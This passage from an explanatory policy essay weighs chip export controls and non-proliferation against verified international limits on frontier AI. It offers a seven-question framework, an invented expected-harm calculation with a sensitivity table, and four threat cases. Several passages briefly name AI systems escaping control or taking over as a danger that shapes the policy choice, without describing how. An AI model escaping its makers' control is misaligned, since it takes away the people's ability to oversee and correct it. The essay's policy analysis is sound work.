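Scher (2025), in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, warns that a government expecting an agreement to bring inspectors in a year might build a secret data centre before they arrive. Tracking chips before negotiations begin would make that harder, but a government that tracks its rival's chips in order to cut off the supply gives the rival a reason to hide them.

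### The price of the whole plan

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the world would go without useful AI abilities, the United States would give up its lead, and industry and financial markets would lose money. They also acknowledge that inspections might leak secrets and that governments might abuse their new powers. In his later paper on research limits, Scher guesses that work on frontier AI would fall to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level.

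The blog post *Escaping the AI Safety Dystopia* (2025) calls an earlier paper by members of the same team an "unsettlingly authoritarian roadmap". It objects that chip tracking, kill switches and central data centres would give governments unprecedented powers of surveillance. Scher and colleagues reply that the alternative is worse, since a superintelligence that obeyed its makers might put between one and ten people in control of the most powerful technology in the world. Their reply depends on superintelligence being fairly close. If it is many decades away, people would be accepting surveillance now to prevent a distant danger.

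The research ban might not survive in American courts. Scher points out that the courts have never settled whether the government can forbid such work by default. A 1979 case about a magazine article on the hydrogen bomb might have answered the question, but the government dropped the case.

Others argue that a short pause would be enough, because AI systems could soon do much of the research needed to make AI safe. Scher and colleagues consider this too risky, since the first systems able to help might be unsafe. The limits they propose would prevent anyone from training more capable systems to find out, so the agreement commits its members to relying mostly on human researchers.

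MIRI's list of costs omits war, although its draft agreement allows members to sabotage or bomb a project that seems to be heading for superintelligence. MIRI argues that frightened states might use force even without an agreement, and that the agreement would give them other options to try first. Members would promise not to treat a justified attack as aggression, but a country that refused to join would not be bound by that promise. If that country were Russia, it could retaliate with nuclear weapons.

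## When non-proliferation is the better choice

A government that cannot get the whole plan, or does not want it, has to decide whether to put more effort into denying AI to outsiders or into negotiating limits that rivals can verify. It can look for evidence on seven questions that bear on this choice.

1. Does the danger come from outsiders or from leading states? Denial helps most when one copy of a model and a few chips are enough to cause the harm. It does little when the harm takes the world's largest clusters, because the leading states already own them.
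2. Are there few suppliers, and do they agree? Officials can list every company able to supply the chip or model, then check whether all the governments concerned would refuse the same buyers.
3. Must the limit hold for months or for decades? The answer depends on how long defenders need to prepare and how soon outsiders could train an equally capable model themselves.
4. Would a single failure be catastrophic? Some chips and models always get through, so officials have to ask what one leak could do.
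5. Can national technical means, such as a state's own satellites and signals interception, detect cheating? If so, rivals can limit themselves without inspectors, and non-proliferation loses its main advantage.
6. Are the verification tools ready? If engineers still need years, non-proliferation can start sooner.
7. Would rivals sign? A state can withhold its chips without a rival's consent, but it cannot inspect the rival's data centres that way.

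The choice between non-proliferation and verification depends most on the source of the danger. Verification is harder to get if rivals refuse to sign an agreement or the tools are not ready, but that does not make non-proliferation any better at stopping a race between states that already have the chips. Likewise, inspections can reassure states that want to hold back, but as Daley writes, they cannot "manufacture a mutual interest in restraint where none exists".

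The possibility of a catastrophe is a reason to deny access to dangerous models, but also not to rely on denial alone. Emery-Xu and colleagues think that if AI leads to highly destructive weapons that cannot be defended against, limiting how many actors have them will probably be essential. Suppose that each holder of a dangerous model has a 1% chance of causing a disaster in any year. With 100 holders, the chance of at least one disaster in a year is 63%. With ten holders, it is just under 10%, but the chance over a decade is still 63%.

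Rivals can make cheating easier to detect without allowing on-site inspections. In the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union promised not to deliberately conceal activities from each other's national technical means of verification. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest a similar promise for large data centres. It would help verify an agreement on the size or number of data centres, but not one on what their chips compute.

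Whether rivals would sign is the hardest question to answer in advance. In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Hatz (2025) reviews 43 studies that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. In one, Boudreaux and colleagues argue that the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only once the superpowers were vulnerable to each other. They think a similar agreement on AI is unlikely until the major powers agree on what a stable balance would look like. If they are right, a non-proliferation treaty faces much the same obstacle as a verified limit, and only measures that a state can take alone avoid it.

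A clear leader has little reason to accept limits, so Emery-Xu and colleagues think verified limits may be easiest to agree on before anyone pulls far ahead.

### An illustrative comparison

A simple calculation shows how the answers interact. All its numbers are invented. Let the risk from outsiders over the next ten years be 6 and the risk from leading states be 4, in arbitrary units of expected harm. Non-proliferation has an 80% chance of working, and if it works it halves the risk from outsiders. Verification has only a 20% chance of coming into force, but if it does it cuts all the risk by 70%. The expected reductions are

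non-proliferation: 0.8 × 0.5 × 6 = 2.4

verification: 0.2 × 0.7 × (6 + 4) = 1.4

Non-proliferation is the better choice here. If the risk from leading states were 30 instead of 4, verification would be better, because it would remove about 5.0 while non-proliferation would still remove 2.4. The table shows how much each number would have to change, with the others held fixed, to reverse the ranking.

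| Number changed | Starting value | Ranking flips if leading-state risk is 4 | Ranking flips if leading-state risk is 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk from outsiders | 6 | Below 2.2 | Above 16.2 |
| Risk from leading states | 4 or 30 | Above 11.1 | Below 11.1 |
| Chance that non-proliferation works | 80% | Below 47% | Never |
| Share of outsider risk it removes | 50% | Below 29% | Never |
| Chance that verification comes into force | 20% | Above 34% | Below 9.5% |
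| Share of all risk it removes | 70% | Never | Below 33% |

When the leading states pose little risk, verification would be the worse choice even if success removed all 10 units of risk, because a 20% chance of success gives an expected reduction of only 2 units. When they pose a great deal, denial would be the worse choice even if success removed all the risk from outsiders, because an 80% chance of success gives an expected reduction of only 4.8 units. With these chances of success, verification is better once the leading states pose about 1.9 times as much risk as outsiders. Two people who agree on everything about chips, inspectors and diplomacy could still disagree about policy if one thinks that ratio is above 1.9 and the other thinks it is below.

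The calculation assumes that both policies work for the full ten years. Suppose instead that the risk is spread evenly over the decade, that non-proliferation fails after three years, and that verification takes five years to set up. Non-proliferation then reduces the risk by only 0.72. Verification reduces it by 0.70 if the leading-state risk is 4, and by 2.5 if the leading-state risk is 30.

Denial can also weaken for political reasons. Emery-Xu and colleagues point out that companies press harder to sell as the threat seems to fade. After the Cold War, the looser Wassenaar Arrangement replaced CoCom, the strict Western committee on exports to communist countries.

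The most important omission is that a government can pursue both policies. If their chances of success are independent, and verification removes 70% of the risk that denial leaves, the two together reduce risk by 3.5 when the leading-state risk is 4 and by 7.1 when it is 30. In both cases, this is a larger reduction than the better single policy achieves.

But the chances may not be independent, because export controls aimed at a rival can make the rival less willing to sign an agreement. With a leading-state risk of 30, doing both is worse than verification alone if the controls lower the chance of an agreement from 20% to below about 11%. With a risk of 4, doing both is always better. So a government that worries mainly about a race has to be much more careful about whom it denies chips to than one that worries mainly about terrorists.

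The comparison also leaves out each policy's costs, as well as a third option that Emery-Xu and colleagues call an international monopoly. A single international body would develop the most advanced AI and control the chips needed for it. Inspectors would not have to judge whether each state's training runs were allowed, since no state could carry out such runs by itself. In 1946, American officials proposed something similar for nuclear technology in the Acheson–Lilienthal Report, but the proposal failed. An AI monopoly would require states to give up considerable sovereignty, and whoever captured the body would gain enormous power.

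### Four cases

The seven questions give different answers for different threats.

| Question | Terrorist seeking help with a pathogen | Small state seeking a frontier training cluster | Leading states racing to automate AI research | Model already released openly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source of danger | Outsider | Outsider | Leading states | Anyone |
| Suppliers few and agreed? | Few, but divided over open models | Few, and mostly agreed | Both states have their own laboratories | Anyone can pass on a copy |
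| How long must the limit hold? | Until defences are ready, perhaps years | Years or decades | Possibly decades | Too late for this model |
| One failure catastrophic? | Possibly | Probably not at once | Possibly | Depends on the model |
| Can national technical means detect cheating? | No | Probably | They can find sites, but not see the work inside | No |
| Verification tools ready? | They would not find the terrorist | Mostly, for counting chips | No | No tool can find every copy |
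| Would rivals sign? | Perhaps, if the rule is narrow | Perhaps | Not so far | It would make little difference |
| Better choice | Non-proliferation | Non-proliferation, with inspection of the small state | Verification, if states can get it | Neither |

Terrorism is the clearest case for non-proliferation. Hendrycks and colleagues want to restrain the superpowers by threatening sabotage, which would influence their intentions. Terrorists are less predictable, so governments have to limit their capabilities instead. Inspectors in American and Chinese data centres would not find a terrorist group, and a cap on training would help only if it took effect before anyone had built a model worth stealing.

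Non-proliferation may not delay access for long enough. Open models trail closed ones by months, while some medical defences take years. Some people have suggested to Toner that defenders will always be ahead because they have newer models, which could, for instance, help develop vaccines against viruses designed with older ones. She thinks this can work to some extent in some cases. Someone still has to test and manufacture the vaccine, which a better model may not speed up much. Non-proliferation is still the right choice here, mainly because it gives people time to build other defences.

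Chip controls would work better against the small state, but it might still evade them. It could repeat Grok 4's training in a year with about 16,000 H100s, assuming the chip speed used in the draft superintelligence treaty. These would cost about $500 million at 2025 prices, which many governments could afford. Tavenner cites an estimate that smugglers brought at least 450,000 advanced chips into China in two years, and 16,000 is less than 4% of that. Customs officers alone are therefore unlikely to stop the small state from getting enough chips. But a site with 16,000 chips is hard to hide from satellites, and other governments would have most of a year to respond.

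Hendrycks and colleagues give another reason to stop such a state. Threats of sabotage deter only governments that weigh the consequences, so a reckless regime with a large stock of chips could also upset the balance between the superpowers.

Denial works better here if the small state also admits inspectors, as buyers of nuclear plants do. The chip agreement and the monitoring agency that Belfield proposes could each give states a reason to take part in the other. The nuclear regime developed this way, with the IAEA starting work about a decade before the Non-Proliferation Treaty. As in that regime, the small state would undergo most of the inspection.

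Denial that only partly succeeds can make AI development less safe. Emery-Xu and colleagues warn that a state with serious security fears and less computing power than its rivals may be less willing to accept a "safety tax", the extra cost of developing AI carefully. If controls leave such a state with half the chips it wanted, it might build a less capable system and test it less. Offering it protection or access to foreign models would reduce this danger more than slightly tightening the controls would.

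In the race to automate AI research, non-proliferation achieves least and verification is hardest. However, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* mentions that international cooperation might be unnecessary if strong export controls and very strong security for model weights preserved the American lead. This would address the danger that China automates AI research first. It would not stop an American laboratory from losing control of its own system, although a government with a secure lead would at least be able to slow down.

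Such a lead may also be hard to protect. Hatz describes a study by Toby Ord, who found that Soviet spies undermined the secrecy of the Manhattan Project. Ord concludes that even with security as tight as at the project's Los Alamos laboratory, the key ideas in AI would leak and rival teams would stay close behind.

Verification addresses the right danger here, but it has to work quickly. Daley writes that inspectors who discover a forbidden run only after someone has trained and copied the model have provided "information, not a warning". A run the size of Grok 4's takes about two months on 100,000 chips, so inspectors who came every three months might find only the finished model. Daley therefore wants monitoring during training, a fast way to challenge suspicious activity, and escalating penalties, such as closer inspection or the loss of market access.

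Emery-Xu and colleagues propose that each state ask how soon it would discover a violation, how long the violator would need to reach the forbidden capability, and whether anyone could stop the violator between discovery and that point. Each state would also want to know what position it would be in if the agreement collapsed.

An unusual objection to caps is that holding everyone at the same level keeps rivals close together. Several countries could be waiting just below the threshold, each tempted to cheat. Without a cap, one country might pull so far ahead that the others stopped trying to catch up and nobody had much reason to cut corners. This is a serious problem for a badly monitored cap. But a runaway leader would do little to reassure the country that has lost, or anyone who fears that the leader's system will escape control.

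Neither policy can undo an open release. Governments can still control chips to limit how many copies an attacker runs at once, and they can try to delay the release of the next model.

Barnett and Scher ask whether developers could train models that are safe to publish because users cannot adapt them to dangerous tasks. If they could, this would help with future models, but not with the one already in circulation. Guarding against that model's misuse is left to hospitals, software companies and DNA suppliers. This case best fits Horowitz and Kahn's argument, in AI Frontiers, that a nuclear framework distracts from governing AI sector by sector.

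### Which danger an author fears most

Barnett and Scher's *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* describes four ways governments might respond to advanced AI. In the first, they build an "off switch", the technical and legal capacity to stop dangerous projects anywhere, and use it to halt frontier development. In the second, the US government takes over the AI race and tries to gain lasting control of the technology worldwide. The third resembles the present, with private companies in charge and little regulation. In the fourth, states hold one another back by threatening sabotage.

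Barnett and Scher rate each scenario for four dangers. One is lock-in, in which the world gets stuck with harmful values or conditions, such as a permanent global dictatorship.

| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off switch and halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US national project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light-touch regulation | High | High | Medium | Medium |
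| Threat of sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

Barnett and Scher rate the risk of misuse as low in every scenario except light-touch regulation, which they expect to lead to the open release of very capable models. Someone who feared only terrorists could therefore choose among the other three by convenience, and would have little reason to choose a halt, which is difficult to arrange and delays the benefits of AI. The halt is the only scenario with a low rating for loss of control, so someone who feared that would want it. No scenario has a low rating for permanent dictatorship, and someone who feared that would mainly want to avoid the national project.

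The halt does at least as well as every alternative in all four columns. If the ratings are right, no other scenario comes out ahead, however the dangers are weighted. A critic would have to dispute the ratings, or argue that states will never agree to a halt or manage to enforce it.

Barnett and Scher explicitly assume that whoever wins a race to superintelligence will probably lose control of it, so an American victory would be about as bad as a Chinese one. If control were easy, who won would matter a great deal, and Americans would have a much stronger case for denying chips to China. They also assume that defences will often fail, particularly against biological weapons. A reader with more faith in vaccines and DNA screening could accept lighter regulation.

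They also assume that a halt is politically and technically possible. In the illustrative comparison, if the leading-state risk is 30, verification is the better choice even if an agreement has only about a 10% chance of happening. If the risk is 4, that chance must be more than a third. Authors who most fear loss of control can therefore favour an agreement that they think will probably never happen.

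Non-proliferation is part of more than one of these scenarios. The national project needs export controls and secure laboratories to win, and the halt needs them to keep others from starting again. A rival that sees only the controls cannot tell which of the two is coming, so there is reason to discuss their purpose with the rival early, although it may not believe what it hears.

Emery-Xu and colleagues, who focus on competition between states, regard a non-proliferation regime as the most feasible international option, provided that its members also agree on how to use AI and compensate the countries they exclude. Even so, Emery-Xu and colleagues conclude that it is too soon to tell whether non-proliferation, verification or a monopoly is most feasible.

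Toner finds that many supporters of non-proliferation justify it by pointing to terrorists and hackers, though they worry at least as much about AI systems taking over. She suspects that they cite misuse as a "fig leaf" because it sounds more respectable. A government persuaded by this argument might try to keep models from terrorists but leave the largest laboratories free to build the systems these supporters fear.
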